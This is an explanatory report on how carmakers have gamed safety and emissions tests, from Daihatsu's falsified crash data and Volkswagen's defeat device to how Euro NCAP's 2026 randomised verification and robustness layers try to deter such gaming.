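Daihatsu staff set off the airbags with timers because the company had not finished developing the unit that detects a crash and inflates them. A test with a timer can show how well an airbag protects someone once it inflates, but not whether it would inflate in a real crash.

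Some of the false entries hid errors that had made a test harder to pass. In a pedestrian test of the Copen sports car, the impact was faster than the rules allowed, and staff wrote down a lower speed to avoid having to explain the error to the examiners.

An examiner's presence did not always prevent cheating. Before a 1998 frontal crash test of a Hijet truck, staff prepared readings from a rehearsal in case the dummy's head hit something in the cabin and produced an abnormal reading. After the crash, they swapped the rehearsal readings into the measuring system and gave the printout to the examiner.

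Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) reports that Daihatsu's irregularities affected 64 models and three engines, including 22 models that Toyota sold. The earliest case dated from 1989, but cheating became more common from 2014.

### Why Daihatsu's staff cheated

The committee mainly blamed Daihatsu's development schedule. The company prided itself on developing cars quickly, and its timetables left no time for problems. Official tests came last, so any earlier delay left less time for them. Crash tests also destroy cars, and Daihatsu limited the number of test cars to save money, so staff often had only one chance to pass. AFPBB News' *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests* reported that the committee's chair, Makoto Kaiami, described the attitude as "No failure can be forgiven".

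The committee found no sign that senior managers had ordered or knowingly tolerated the cheating. With a few exceptions, it involved nobody above the leaders of small teams. But managers knew too little about the tests to help, so staff stopped bringing problems to them. From 2013, one department ran many of the crash tests, wrote up the results and prepared the official forms, and nobody outside it compared the forms with the results.

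Daihatsu's executives also missed a warning. In 2019 and 2020, after errors in several applications, two departments reported at a meeting attended by top management that the test cars did not fully match the production cars. Fixing this properly would have required a longer schedule, but Daihatsu added only two weeks and updated only the parts it thought affected performance. The committee described those who cheated as ordinary employees with no good way out, and held the executives responsible.

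These motives don't fit Goodhart's law very well, because Daihatsu's staff mostly wanted to get through the test without delaying the launch, rather than to get a better score. Everyone assumed the car would pass.

### Were the Daihatsu cars unsafe?

Most of the cars met the legal standard when the authorities tested them properly. By June 2024 Japan's transport ministry had checked 45 models and four engines. All the engines and 42 of the models passed. The other three models, truck versions of one vehicle sold as the Daihatsu Gran Max, Toyota Town Ace and Mazda Bongo, failed the standard for fuel leaks after a rear impact.

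The ministry had already revoked the type approval of these three trucks in January because Daihatsu had used timers to fire the airbags in their frontal crash tests. Daihatsu's own review had not found the fuel leak problem. In December 2023 the company told the ministry it had confirmed that 141 of 142 irregularities in its Japanese applications were harmless, and that one possible failure was still under investigation. An outside testing firm, TÜV Rheinland Japan, had endorsed the review. Government inspectors then found 14 more irregularities.

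Daihatsu did report one possible failure, which shows how a shortcut in testing can hide a real fault. It had tested the airbags of the Cast and its Toyota twin, the Pixis Joy, with a different control unit from the one in production cars. During later checks, it found that the doors might not unlock properly after a side impact. Daihatsu recalled 322,740 of these cars because all the doors could lock and delay a rescue, according to the ministry's *Vehicle Safety/Pollution Recall Campaign in Japan* (2024).

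Passing these checks shows only that a car meets the legal minimum, not that it protects people as well as its rivals do.

### Toyota's defence that its tests were harsher

After the Daihatsu case, the ministry told 85 vehicle and parts makers to check their own records. Five reported irregularities: Toyota, Mazda, Yamaha, Honda and Suzuki. In June 2024, Toyota reported six kinds of irregularity involving seven models.

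| Test and models | What the rules required | What Toyota did | Toyota's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear impact: Crown, Sienta | A 1,100 kg barrier | Used an 1,800 kg barrier | The test was harsher |
| Pedestrian's head: Corolla | An impact at 50 degrees | Used 65 degrees | The test was harsher |
| Frontal crash: Crown, Isis | Airbags fired by the car's own system | Fired them with a timer | This was harsher in the Isis; in the Crown it made sure the airbags inflated |
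| Pedestrian protection: Corolla, Sienta, Crown | Impacts at agreed points | Used data from other points, or from one side for both | The two sides gave the same results |
| Shifting luggage: Yaris Cross | A new type of luggage block | Used data from tests with the old type | It should have repeated the test |
| Engine power: Lexus RX | A test of the engine as designed | Adjusted the engine's controls to reach the target | This case was "different in nature" |

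Toyota's defence is reasonable for some of these tests. At the same speed, an 1,800 kg barrier carries 64% more energy than an 1,100 kg one. If nothing else changes, a fuel system that survives a hit from the heavier barrier should also survive one from the lighter barrier.

Inspectors also discovered that Toyota had put dummies in the cars for these tests, against the rules and without reporting it. For the Sienta, staff had changed the car's recorded weight as well. Toyota's chairman, Akio Toyoda, told the company's news outlet, Toyota Times, that 1,800 kg was the American standard. But according to the ministry's list of irregularities, the United States abolished that rule in 2006 and Toyota's barrier differed in shape from the old American one, so the test matched neither Japanese nor American rules.

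The defence is weaker still for the Crown's airbags. Toyota Times listed the tests that used a timer among those run under stricter conditions. But according to the ministry, Toyota used a timer in the Crown because faulty wiring in the prototype might have stopped the airbags from firing, so the timer made the test more likely to succeed.

Toyota didn't defend the Lexus case in this way. The engine had produced too little power, so staff adjusted its control system and submitted the new result. Toyota later traced the shortfall to a partly collapsed silencer on the test equipment, so the engine may have been fine, but the staff didn't know that when they changed the result.

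Inspectors later found irregularities in seven more Toyota models, none of which the company had reported. In the Camry, Toyota tested a different steering wheel from the one it had declared, then swapped the photographs in its report. In the Lexus LM, it ran side-impact tests with door trim that differed from the production version, much as Daihatsu had. According to Toyota's own list, staff in another case rounded down an impact speed that had exceeded the limit.

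In July 2024 the ministry ordered Toyota to reform its testing procedures. All seven models Toyota had reported met the standard, as did the Noah and Voxy, which the inspectors had added. The ministry asked the foreign authorities that had approved the other six models to check them.

The 31 models from the other four firms also met the standards. Honda accounted for 22 of them, mostly because of false entries in noise tests. Mazda's cases were more serious because it had altered crash-test cars for three older models and rewritten engine control software for power tests of two models still on sale.

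Cheating on emissions tests has hidden failures more often than cheating on crash tests. In a December 2024 report that reviewed earlier scandals, the transport ministry's expert panel said that Toyota Industries, which makes engines for forklifts and other machinery, had falsified tests of five engines, three of which broke the emissions rules. Staff had rewritten control software, replaced parts partway through durability tests and swapped results. One likely reason for the difference is that most modern cars pass the minimum crash standards comfortably, while emissions limits are hard to meet without making an engine more expensive or less powerful.

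### Volkswagen's software and the move to road tests

Volkswagen cheated on official emissions tests with software in its diesel cars. The software detected when a car was being tested and turned the pollution controls up. In normal driving it turned them down, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The fraud didn't require specially prepared cars or false paperwork.

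Road tests exposed the fraud. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. Two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, although both met it in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so it was achievable on the road. Volkswagen admitted the deception to US regulators in 2015. The scandal cost the company more than €33 billion in compensation, fines and recalls, according to *Tesla under spotlight as software codes relating to crash test agencies discovered*.

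To catch Volkswagen, testers had to measure its cars in conditions that the software didn't detect as the official test. A laboratory could not have caught the company by buying a car anonymously and repeating that test, because customers' cars had the same software as the test cars.

Other diesels also polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, usually without software like Volkswagen's. When the British government tested popular models in 2016, diesels built to the latest European standard emitted an average of 500 mg of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, compared with a laboratory limit of 80 mg. The government found no other carmaker using a device like Volkswagen's, but many cars reduced their pollution controls in cold weather, which manufacturers said was necessary to protect the engine.

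Courts are still deciding which practices were legal optimisation and which were cheating. In July 2026 the UK High Court rejected most of the claims against Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën in the first round of a large diesel case (Vimal, 2026, *Carmakers win bulk of first UK High Court diesel emissions ruling*).

The European Union responded by adding a test on public roads, which became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. At first diesels could emit up to 168 mg/km on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit. The EU later reduced this to 120 mg/km, about 1.5 times the laboratory limit. A car that emitted 500 mg/km would have produced about three times what the first road limit allowed.

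These are legal limits, not measured averages, and they apply only within a set range of temperatures and driving styles. But roadside measurements have found much lower emissions from diesels approved under the new rules. Carmakers could therefore build cleaner diesels once their cars had to be clean on the road. Japan now measures the emissions of randomly chosen approved diesel cars on ordinary roads too.

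### Why the fuel economy gap persisted

The European road test sets limits for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides but not for fuel consumption. Official fuel figures still come from a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that new European cars used about 9% more fuel than their official figures in 2001 and 42% more in 2015. The EU then introduced a more realistic laboratory test, and the gap narrowed. Petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 used about a fifth more fuel than their official figures, according to their built-in fuel meters.

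Some of this gap would exist without gaming, because drivers use air conditioning, sit in traffic and travel faster than the test requires. Carmakers could also legally exploit loose rules, for instance by testing the lightest version of a car on the most favourable tyres. Some went further than the rules allowed. In a laboratory test, the car runs on rollers whose resistance is set beforehand to imitate air resistance and tyre friction. In 2016 Mitsubishi admitted that it had calculated these settings by an unauthorised method and then manipulated them, so its cars appeared to use less fuel.

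The economists Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee modelled this kind of gaming in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies* (2021). They studied the European market, where carmakers have to meet targets for carbon dioxide emissions. They found "startling increases" in gaming, but also that buyers usually benefited overall, even when the official figures misled them.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a carmaker has to reduce a model's official fuel consumption. Real improvements would cost €1,000 per car and save the owner €600 in fuel. Gaming the test would cost €100 per car and save no fuel. If competition forces the carmaker to pass on its lower costs, the gamed car is €900 cheaper. Its owner spends €600 more on fuel but is still €300 better off than the owner of the improved car.

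Buyers who trust a false figure can also lose by choosing the wrong car. In much of the range that Reynaert and Sallee considered, this loss was about a tenth as large as the gain from lower prices. This net gain depends on strict targets that push carmakers into improvements costing more than the fuel they save. If the improvements in the example saved €1,200 in fuel, gaming would leave the buyer €300 worse off.

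The buyers' gain comes partly at everyone else's expense, because the extra fuel adds to climate change. Reynaert and Sallee also calculate that targets roughly triple what a firm gains by gaming when all its rivals are honest.

The finding applies only partly to safety ratings. No law requires a carmaker to earn five stars, and a buyer misled about crash protection risks injury rather than a higher fuel bill. Pedestrian braking is a closer match, because if a carmaker saves money on a system that works only in the test, the buyer may get a cheaper car while pedestrians bear most of the risk.

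### Has a driver assistance system ever recognised a safety test?

There is no confirmed case of a driver assistance system that recognised a safety test and behaved differently during it. The best-known allegation concerned Tesla, and the published evidence does not support it.

In September 2022 a hacker known as Green, who studies Tesla's software, wrote on Twitter that the company had added "ANCAP support" to its code. Green said the code already named Euro NCAP, its Korean counterpart and i-VISTA, a Chinese testing organisation. In the same post, which NZ Autocar reproduced, Green claimed that Tesla gave testing organisations one-off versions of its software, and asked whether these had "tweaked settings?". InsideEVs' *No Evidence Tesla Cheated Crash Testing* pointed out that this last part was only a question. Green had found the organisations' names in the code but had no proof that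 the car braked or steered differently in a test.

The claim came just after Tesla's Model Y had scored 98% for safety assistance in Euro NCAP's tests and earned the highest overall score under the protocol of the time.

Euro NCAP examined the software updates that Tesla had sent to the test cars and found no fault. It also asked Tesla whether the cars used GPS to detect that they were at a test track. According to Electrek, Tesla "absolutely" denied this. Tesla said the names only identified the region a car was configured for, since laws and road markings differ between regions. Euro NCAP's programme director, Aled Williams, said the ANCAP entry had appeared when Tesla began selling the Model Y in Australasia.

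In Tesla North's *‘No Evidence’ Tesla Tried to ‘Cheat’ Safety Tests, Says Euro NCAP*, Green was not convinced by the explanation and called it odd because there was no sign of a similar entry for Japan, which has its own road signs and markings. It is also unclear why a company would name a region after a rating body, though the odd label is not evidence of cheating.

NHTSA said it was discussing the reports with Tesla, and IIHS said it didn't have enough concrete information to comment, according to autoevolution's *NHTSA Is Taking a Look Into the Tesla Code*. NHTSA's name wasn't in the code.

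Euro NCAP's investigation doesn't completely clear Tesla. Euro NCAP was still asking the company for more information when it announced its findings in October 2022, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Euro NCAP has found no evidence Tesla attempted to cheat safety tests*. Euro NCAP also relied on Tesla's statements about GPS, and it hasn't published a technical account of how it examined the software.

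A car could technically recognise a safety test, because real driving rarely involves an empty background, a soft dummy moving at exactly 5 km/h and a robot turning the steering wheel. The altered tests that exposed weak braking around traffic cones can't show whether a car does this, because a system merely tuned to the standard test could also do worse when the test changes.

A better check would change only details that don't affect the danger. Testers could run the same scenario at an unfamiliar track, block the GPS signal or replace the steering robot with a human driver. If a car braked much less in any of these runs, the carmaker would need a good explanation.

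## How does Euro NCAP check carmakers' claims since 2026?

Under rules that took effect in January 2026, carmakers predict their own results in most of Euro NCAP's crash avoidance tests, and Euro NCAP checks a random sample of the predictions on the track. This lets Euro NCAP cover far more situations than it could test on its own, though it may seem too trusting after Daihatsu invented test results.

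The tests now cover many more cases. For example, the scenario in which the car ahead brakes had four versions before 2026, which differed only in the following distance and how hard that car braked, according to Palao and colleagues. It now has 11 speeds, from 30 to 130 km/h, and seven impact locations, which make 77 grid cells. A carmaker could tune a system to four known cases, but it can't know which of the 77 cells a laboratory will pick.

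### From a prediction to a score

Euro NCAP's July 2026 protocol for frontal collisions sets out this procedure for each scenario:

1. Before testing begins, the carmaker predicts a colour for every grid cell. Green is the best result, followed by yellow, orange, brown and red.
2. Euro NCAP converts the colours into points. In the standard range, which covers the basic speeds and impact locations, a green cell earns 1, yellow 0.75, orange 0.5, brown 0.25 and red nothing. The average of these, multiplied by the points available for the scenario, is the claimed score.
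3. Euro NCAP draws three to five cells at random from the standard range and two from the extended range, which covers harder conditions such as higher speeds. It leaves out any cell that the maker predicted would be red.
4. The laboratory runs those cells on the track. The car passes a test if it does at least as well as the predicted colour.
5. The number of passes determines how much of the claimed score the car keeps.

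For a maker that claims points in all 27 frontal scenarios, this adds up to about 130 track tests.

Carmakers can base their predictions on simulations or submit them without supporting evidence, which Euro NCAP calls a self-claim. With a self-claim, a second failed test in the standard range reduces the score to zero.

| Standard-range tests passed | Share of a self-claimed score kept | Share of a simulated score kept |
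|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 67% |
| 1 of 3 | 0% | 33% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 of 5 | 0% | 60% |
| 2 of 5 | 0% | 40% |
| 1 of 5 | 0% | 20% |

Suppose a scenario has 20 standard cells and is worth 2 points. The carmaker predicts 14 green cells, 4 yellow and 2 red. The cells earn 14 + 3 + 0 = 17 out of 20, so the claimed score is 1.7 points. If the car passes two of three tests, it keeps 1.14 points. If it passes only one, it keeps 0.56 points with a simulated claim and nothing with a self-claim.

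Results vary a little between laboratories, so Euro NCAP allows 2 km/h either way when it checks a prediction. In a test at 60 km/h, yellow means hitting the target at no more than 10 km/h, but a yellow prediction still passes at 12 km/h. A maker that knows its car hits the target at 11 km/h could therefore predict yellow and claim 75% of the marks instead of the 50% the result deserves. This would be risky, because it would leave only 1 km/h of the allowance for variation between laboratories.

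If a car falls short in a standard test, its maker can pay for two more runs, and the car must succeed in both. This mainly helps systems that are already reliable. If a system succeeds in a share q of runs, its chance of passing rises from q to q + (1 − q)q². That raises a 90% chance to about 98%, but a 50% chance only to about 63%.

### Does it pay to exaggerate?

Suppose a car avoids the target in a share p of a scenario's standard cells and deserves red in the rest. An honest maker predicts exactly that, passes every test and scores p. A maker that instead claims green for every cell starts with a perfect claimed score, but has only a probability p of passing each test.

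With three tests, the exaggerating maker keeps everything if all three pass and two-thirds if exactly two pass. Its average score is

p³ + (2/3) × 3p²(1 − p) = 2p² − p³

Compared with honesty, it loses p − (2p² − p³) = p(1 − p)². With five tests, its average score is

p⁵ + 0.8 × 5p⁴(1 − p) = 4p⁴ − 3p⁵

The table gives the results as points out of 100.

| Cells that are truly green | Honest claim | All green, three tests | All green, five tests |
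|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 15.6 |
| 70% | 70 | 63.7 | 45.6 |
| 90% | 90 | 89.1 | 85.3 |

Exaggeration loses points on average in every row, but a good system loses very few. At 90%, the loss is under 1 point with three track tests and about 5 points with five. Most scenarios get three tests, and only those in which a car or motorcycle crosses at a junction get five.

Smaller exaggerations cost less. If the true share is 70% and the maker claims 80%, it loses only about 1 point with three tests.

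The averages also don't show how much luck can change a score. A carmaker whose car is actually green in 90% of cells has a 73% chance of passing all three tests, which would give it 100 points instead of 90. A carmaker that expects to fall just short of a star might take that chance, although good and bad luck will tend to cancel out across scenarios.

These figures assume that the draws are independent, every cell is wholly green or wholly red, and the percentage of passes multiplies the claimed score. They leave out repeat runs and any damage to the carmaker's reputation. Real grids contain many cells near a boundary, where the speed allowance and the repeat runs make the penalty for a slightly optimistic prediction smaller than the formulas give.

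Euro NCAP could deter exaggeration better by cancelling the whole score after one failure, but that would also punish carmakers for honest mistakes. If a carmaker's predictions were right 95% of the time, at least one of three tests would fail in about one scenario in seven. The current rule imposes only a modest penalty for the first failure, which seems a sensible compromise for three tests.

The extended range has a worse flaw, because a maker can raise its average score there by exaggerating. A cell counts in full if the maker predicts any colour but red, and Euro NCAP then rounds the total down, so a maker that claims at least 75% of the cells but not all of them gets 75% of the points. Suppose a car can manage 90% of the cells. An honest claim gets 75% of the points. Claiming every cell gets 100% if the car passes both tests, which happens 81% of the time, and nothing otherwise, for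 an average of 81%. The effect is small, because the extended range carries only about a tenth of the points, but Euro NCAP could remove the incentive by not rounding.

### Claims based on simulation

If a maker uses simulation, each test the car passes earns it a third of its claimed score when there are three tests, and a fifth when there are five. A maker that predicts green everywhere therefore scores p on average, the same as it would with an honest claim. Euro NCAP instead deters exaggeration by checking that the simulation matches the real car.

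Under Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), the carmaker supplies simulated data for the cells after Euro NCAP has drawn them, and a server compares the data with the track results. In most frontal tests, the simulated car must start braking within 0.2 seconds of the real one, or within 0.25 seconds in crossing scenarios. Its impact speed must be within 1 m/s (3.6 km/h) of the real car's, and its deceleration must follow a similar curve. These limits were still provisional in the March 2025 version.

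At least 75% of the tests in each group of scenarios, such as the crossing ones, must match. If too few do, the maker can run its simulations again. If they still don't match, Euro NCAP scores the whole group as self-claims.

A simulation that wrongly shows a car stopping should usually fail this comparison, so the share of matching tests should be close to p. If p is 70%, the maker will usually miss the 75% threshold and face the harsher scoring. If p is 90%, the maker will almost certainly clear the threshold in a group with dozens of tests, and exaggeration then doesn't lower its score on average. The check is therefore better at detecting bad simulations than slightly exaggerated ones.

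The simulation may also assume "perfect perception", meaning that the virtual sensors never miss an object they should be able to detect. It can then show whether the software brakes in time once a pedestrian has been detected, but only the track tests can show whether the camera would have recognised the pedestrian in the first place. AB Dynamics' *Five lessons from the first six months of Euro NCAP 2026* argues that physical testing remains critical. The company sells track equipment and would gain from that conclusion, but the assumption of perfect perception is a good reason to agree.

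### Which changes does Euro NCAP test on the track?

Random draws make it risky to tune a car to a few cells, but every cell still has uncluttered surroundings and steady targets. Euro NCAP's research found that some systems braked much less around cones or parked cars, so it added robustness layers, which are controlled changes to a standard scenario. About 80% of the points for frontal and lane departure collisions go to the standard range, 10% to the extended range and 10% to the layers.

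| What changes | Examples | How Euro NCAP checks the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the car or target | A human driver replaces the robots; the target moves faster or slower, brakes differently, starts closer or crosses at an angle | The laboratory tests one randomly chosen layer per scenario |
| Surroundings and lighting | Darkness, headlamp glare, street clutter, a different arrangement of parked cars | The maker supplies its own data; Euro NCAP may ask for a track test |
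| Type of target, weather and sun | A lorry instead of a car, unusual clothing, rain, fog, low sun | The maker supplies its own data |

For the layers in the first row, Euro NCAP picks one that the carmaker has claimed and applies it to all the standard-range tests in that scenario. If the change makes the test harder, such as when a crossing pedestrian walks 3 km/h faster, the car may do worse than predicted as long as the result isn't red. But the car must still match the predicted result when the pedestrian walks 2 km/h slower, because a slower pedestrian spends longer in the car's path, which makes the test no harder.

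The layer with a human driver is also a partial check for software that recognises a test. It is only partial because a robot steers until four seconds before the expected impact, when a person takes over. That person may look at a phone or the car's screen to avoid reacting to the target. A maker could also avoid this check by leaving the layer unclaimed, because Euro NCAP would then not draw it for testing. The maker would lose about a quarter of a point out of the 100 for crash avoidance across all the scenarios with other cars.

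A single layer is worth little because Euro NCAP divides each scenario's robustness points among all the layers that apply. The braking-car scenario has 0.2 points for nine layers, or about 0.02 points each. If a car fails with a layer, the laboratory repeats the test without that layer, and the failure doesn't lower the standard score.

False claims about layers are therefore a better bet than false claims about cells. Suppose a maker falsely claims that its car copes with pedestrians who cross at an angle. This layer applies to six scenarios, counting day and night separately, and the laboratory picks one of four layers to test in each. If the car fails with a layer in two pedestrian scenarios, Euro NCAP cancels that layer for all of them. The chance of this is about 47% if the maker has claimed all four layers. If the layer isn't cancelled, the maker keeps the points in at least five of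 the six scenarios, while an honest maker would have earned none.

### What still depends on the carmaker's word?

Euro NCAP doesn't normally test some layers on the track, including clutter, which some cars handled badly in its research. Ten layers apply to the scenario in which an adult walks from the near side. The laboratory can draw four of them for track tests, and Euro NCAP relies on the carmaker's data for the other six unless it asks for a test.

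Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) sets out how carmakers should present this evidence. It covers how they validated the system in real driving, what data they used, and how well the system classified objects. This could be better evidence than a track test, since no laboratory can reproduce every kind of rain or low sun. But the carmaker collects the data and wants the points, so it could report only its best results. Palao and colleagues concede that Euro NCAP is "not fully independent" in this part of the rating, and they call the arrangement transitional.

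Euro NCAP also doesn't routinely run track tests for some ordinary grid cells, because the tests could damage the equipment or exceed what its moving targets can do. These include all cells in the head-on scenarios and the 21 of 77 braking-car cells in which the car ahead travels at more than 100 km/h. If a carmaker claims points for such cells, Euro NCAP picks some at random and asks for simulations or data from the carmaker's own track tests. It can run a physical test if it has doubts.

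The changes are also public. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) gives drawings and distances for 18 arrangements of clutter around pedestrians and cyclists. One has four bollards a metre apart in a row 2.25 metres from the centre of the car's path. Others have a street light 23 cm thick, a pair of parked bicycles or a dark SUV. A carmaker can test its cars on every arrangement in advance, so in principle Goodhart's law applies to the layers as well.

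The longer list probably still helps. A system that handles all 18 arrangements has to tell a pedestrian from poles, bins and bicycles, which is close to what it must do on a real street. Carmakers could tune a system to detect a single pedestrian on an empty track without giving it that ability. Publishing the list also lets them check that every laboratory treats them alike. Euro NCAP plans to go further in 2029 by testing anything within a declared range, according to Smy.

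The protocol also allows a car to change its behaviour with the driver's state. For example, automatic braking may react more readily when a camera detects that the driver is distracted. The laboratory then tests the car with a distracted driver or a covered camera, whichever gives the predicted performance. With an attentive driver, the same car may do less in some cells. This can reduce needless braking, but it means the score is based on how the car behaves when it is most ready to intervene.

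### The first results under the 2026 rules

A car's weakest area limits its star rating. Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) sets a minimum score in each area for five stars. These minimums are lower at first to give carmakers time to adapt.

| Area | 2026 | 2027 | From 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe driving | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Crash avoidance | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Crash protection | 80% | 80% | 80% |
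| Post-crash safety | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Among the first three areas, a car can use up to five spare points from one to make up a shortfall in an adjacent one. Suppose a car tested in 2026 scores 57% for safe driving, 67% for crash avoidance and 90% for crash protection. Spare points from crash protection could raise its crash avoidance score to 70%, but not its safe driving score, because crash protection and safe driving aren't adjacent in the scheme. The car would therefore miss its fifth star by three points.

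Other rules stop carmakers from making up for poor protection in one area with better protection in another. A car must earn at least 10 of the 20 points for limiting injuries to pedestrians and cyclists hit by its front end before it can score for braking for them in frontal collisions. A red result for any of a dummy's body regions in the physical crash tests limits the car to four stars. Euro NCAP can also withhold a rating if its own drivers find a car's interventions unacceptable on the road.

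Robustness affects the star rating much less. Low-speed collisions, which account for 20 of the 100 crash avoidance points, have no robustness layers until 2029. The layers make up about a tenth of the other 80 points. A car could therefore lose all of its robustness points, roughly 8 out of 100, and still score up to about 92, when it needs only 70 for five stars. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that a car can earn a moderate to good rating with limited robustness, and expect later versions to give the layers more weight.

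Carmakers have done well so far. The first cars rated under the new rules, the BMW iX3 and Zeekr 7GT, both earned five stars. FIA Region I (2026), which represents motoring clubs, took this as proof that manufacturers were meeting the more demanding standards. In November 2026, nine out of ten cars earned five stars, according to mobiFlip's *Euro NCAP 2026* (2026). The exception, the Nissan Leaf, earned four because it lacks radars, according to iMagazine's *Testy Euro NCAP* (2026).

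The nine-out-of-ten result is weak evidence that carmakers have succeeded, or that they have already learned to game the new scheme, partly because the pass mark is temporarily low. The Škoda Peaq scored 94% for crash protection, the best result under the new rules, but only 65% for safe driving, according to *Deset novih automobila na EuroNCAP testu* (2026). With the same scores in 2028, it could earn four stars at most, even if it had spare crash avoidance points to use. Other cars may have a larger margin. In *Škoda Peaq on huipulla myös turvallisuudessa*, Aake (2026) describes the Mercedes-Benz GLE as ready for the 2027 tests.

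The ten cars may also be unusually well prepared. Euro NCAP assessed a record number of cars in 2025, which *InReview 2025* attributes partly to the announcement of tighter rules for 2026. If makers rushed to have their weaker models tested before the rules changed, the cars left for 2026 would tend to be stronger. The protocols were also published months in advance, so makers could have used that time to make real improvements, to prepare for the published variations, or to do both.

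The track tests can provide better evidence than the stars. Whenever a car fails with a robustness layer, the laboratory repeats the test without it, so Euro NCAP can compare the two results directly. If Euro NCAP published these results for all the cars it tests, along with the number of failed predictions, outsiders could see how often a good score depends on the standard conditions. Failures with the slower pedestrian would be the most revealing, because that test is easier than the standard one.

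## Would secret tests, road drives or crash records be harder to game?

Keeping a test secret stops carmakers from tuning cars to it, but can also discourage them from improving their cars. If a carmaker has to fix ten problems to be sure of passing a secret test of one of them, it may decide to fix none.

### When is it better to hide a test?

The economist Edward Lazear compared exams with speed traps to work out when secrecy helps. In *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004), he imagines a city with too few police to patrol every road. If the city announces where the police are, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If it keeps the locations secret, drivers obey the limit everywhere, or speed everywhere if the risk of a fine is small enough. The published version, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006), concludes that incentives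 should be concentrated where compliance is burdensome.

The same reasoning applies to cars. Suppose there are ten equally important scenarios and a rating body can afford to test only one. Passing earns the carmaker V in extra profit, and solving each scenario costs c. If the rating body announces the scenario, the carmaker solves that one if V is greater than c. If the rating body picks one in secret, each scenario the carmaker solves earns it V/10 on average, so it solves all ten if V/10 is greater than c and none otherwise. The table shows the results when V is €100 million.

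| Cost of solving each scenario | Solved if announced | Solved if secret |
|---|---|---|
| €5 million | 1 | 10 |
| €20 million | 1 | 0 |
| €150 million | 0 | 0 |

If solving a scenario costs €20 million, a shortlist works better than either. When the rating body names four scenarios and picks one of them at random, each is worth €25 million on average, so the carmaker solves all four. Lazear gives a real example from the July 4 weekend of 2004, when the California Highway Patrol announced that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of one motorway.

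Testing more scenarios in secret doesn't strengthen the incentive if the total reward stays the same. With two tests worth V/2 each, solving a scenario still earns V/10 on average. The extra test only makes the result depend less on luck. Speed traps are different because each extra police officer can issue more fines.

Lazear advises teachers to say exactly what a test will cover when the material is hard, and to be vague when it is easy. For cars, this suggests secret tests for changes that cost little once the basic system works, such as handling a slightly different walking speed. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues concluded that carmakers could meet most of Euro NCAP's new requirements by recalibrating software, so secrecy should suit AEB well. Announced tests make more sense for expensive hardware. IIHS reasonably announced which side it would hit in its small overlap test, because that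 encouraged carmakers to improve protection for drivers quickly. Once carmakers had time to redesign their models, choosing the side at random would have been better.

In Lazear's model, solving one scenario doesn't make the others harder to solve, so an announced test can't harm untested areas. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewarding one task can harm another when both compete for the same effort. Suppose that, without a rating, a carmaker's engineers would divide 100 weeks equally between braking on dry roads and braking on snow. If a rating rewards only dry braking, weeks spent on snow earn no points, so the firm moves engineers to dry braking, and braking on snow ends up worse than it would have been without the rating. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when important work is hard to measure, it can be best to weaken the rewards for work that is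 easy to measure.

Toyota's RAV4 fits Lazear's model better. Toyota reinforced only the side that IIHS tested, and there is no sign that it weakened the other. But the RAV4 is just one car, and engineers' time may be scarcer in software, where the same team handles many scenarios.

Schools provide some evidence that predictable tests shape effort. *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era* analysed mathematics and reading tests from three US states under the No Child Left Behind law. A few parts of the curriculum accounted for many of the points, and students did better on questions about the parts that were tested often. However, teachers may also have spent more time on those parts because they were more important.

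### Seven alternatives

| Alternative | What it could catch | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing anywhere within a declared range | Tuning to published speeds and positions | More track runs | Rival cars may face different tests |
| Long road drives | Frequent errors, such as misread signs | Drivers' time | Emergencies are too rare |
| Simulation | Weak spots among thousands of combinations | Building and checking the model | Virtual sensors may work better than real ones |
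| Scenarios from crash videos | Kinds of crash that tests leave out | New track layouts | Videos aren't a random sample of crashes |
| A law that covers a range of speeds | Failures anywhere in the range, in every new model | Redesigns and legal disputes | The law changes slowly |
| Audits and reports after sale | Careless development and rare failures | Specialist staff | Much of the evidence comes from the carmaker |
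| Ratings from crash records | Weaknesses that cause real crashes | Linking and analysing records | Results may arrive too late |

### Testing anywhere within a declared range

Michiel van Ratingen of Euro NCAP wants to replace fixed test points with "domain definition", in which Euro NCAP would declare the limits for speed and layout, then test any point between them. He told Smy that Euro NCAP should eventually do the same for crash tests, which have each used "one speed, one overlap" for 30 years.

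Publishing a range of test conditions works like Lazear's shortlist, because carmakers know the limits of the range but not which point in it will be tested. Under its 2026 rules, Euro NCAP already picks at random from published grid cells, and a continuous range would also cover the gaps between those cells.

Tests at random points are good at catching a system tuned to the published values, because it will fail almost everywhere else. Failures confined to a small part of the range are harder to find. A system that fails in 10% of the range has a 59% chance of passing five random tests (0.9⁵), and a laboratory would need 22 tests for a 90% chance of finding the weakness.

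Fairness is a bigger problem. Suppose a laboratory randomly picks a test speed of 52 km/h for one car and 58 km/h for its rival. With the same brakes, the rival needs 24% more distance to stop. Euro NCAP could use the same secret test points for every car in a given year, but they would stop being secret once the first carmaker had watched its test. It could instead run enough tests for the luck to even out, which costs more, or keep comparing each car with its maker's prediction.

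Van Ratingen said that Euro NCAP would test "whatever we think is interesting to test". A carmaker could then suspect that testers had picked harder points for its car. Choosing the points at random, and recording them before the car arrives, would be easier to defend.

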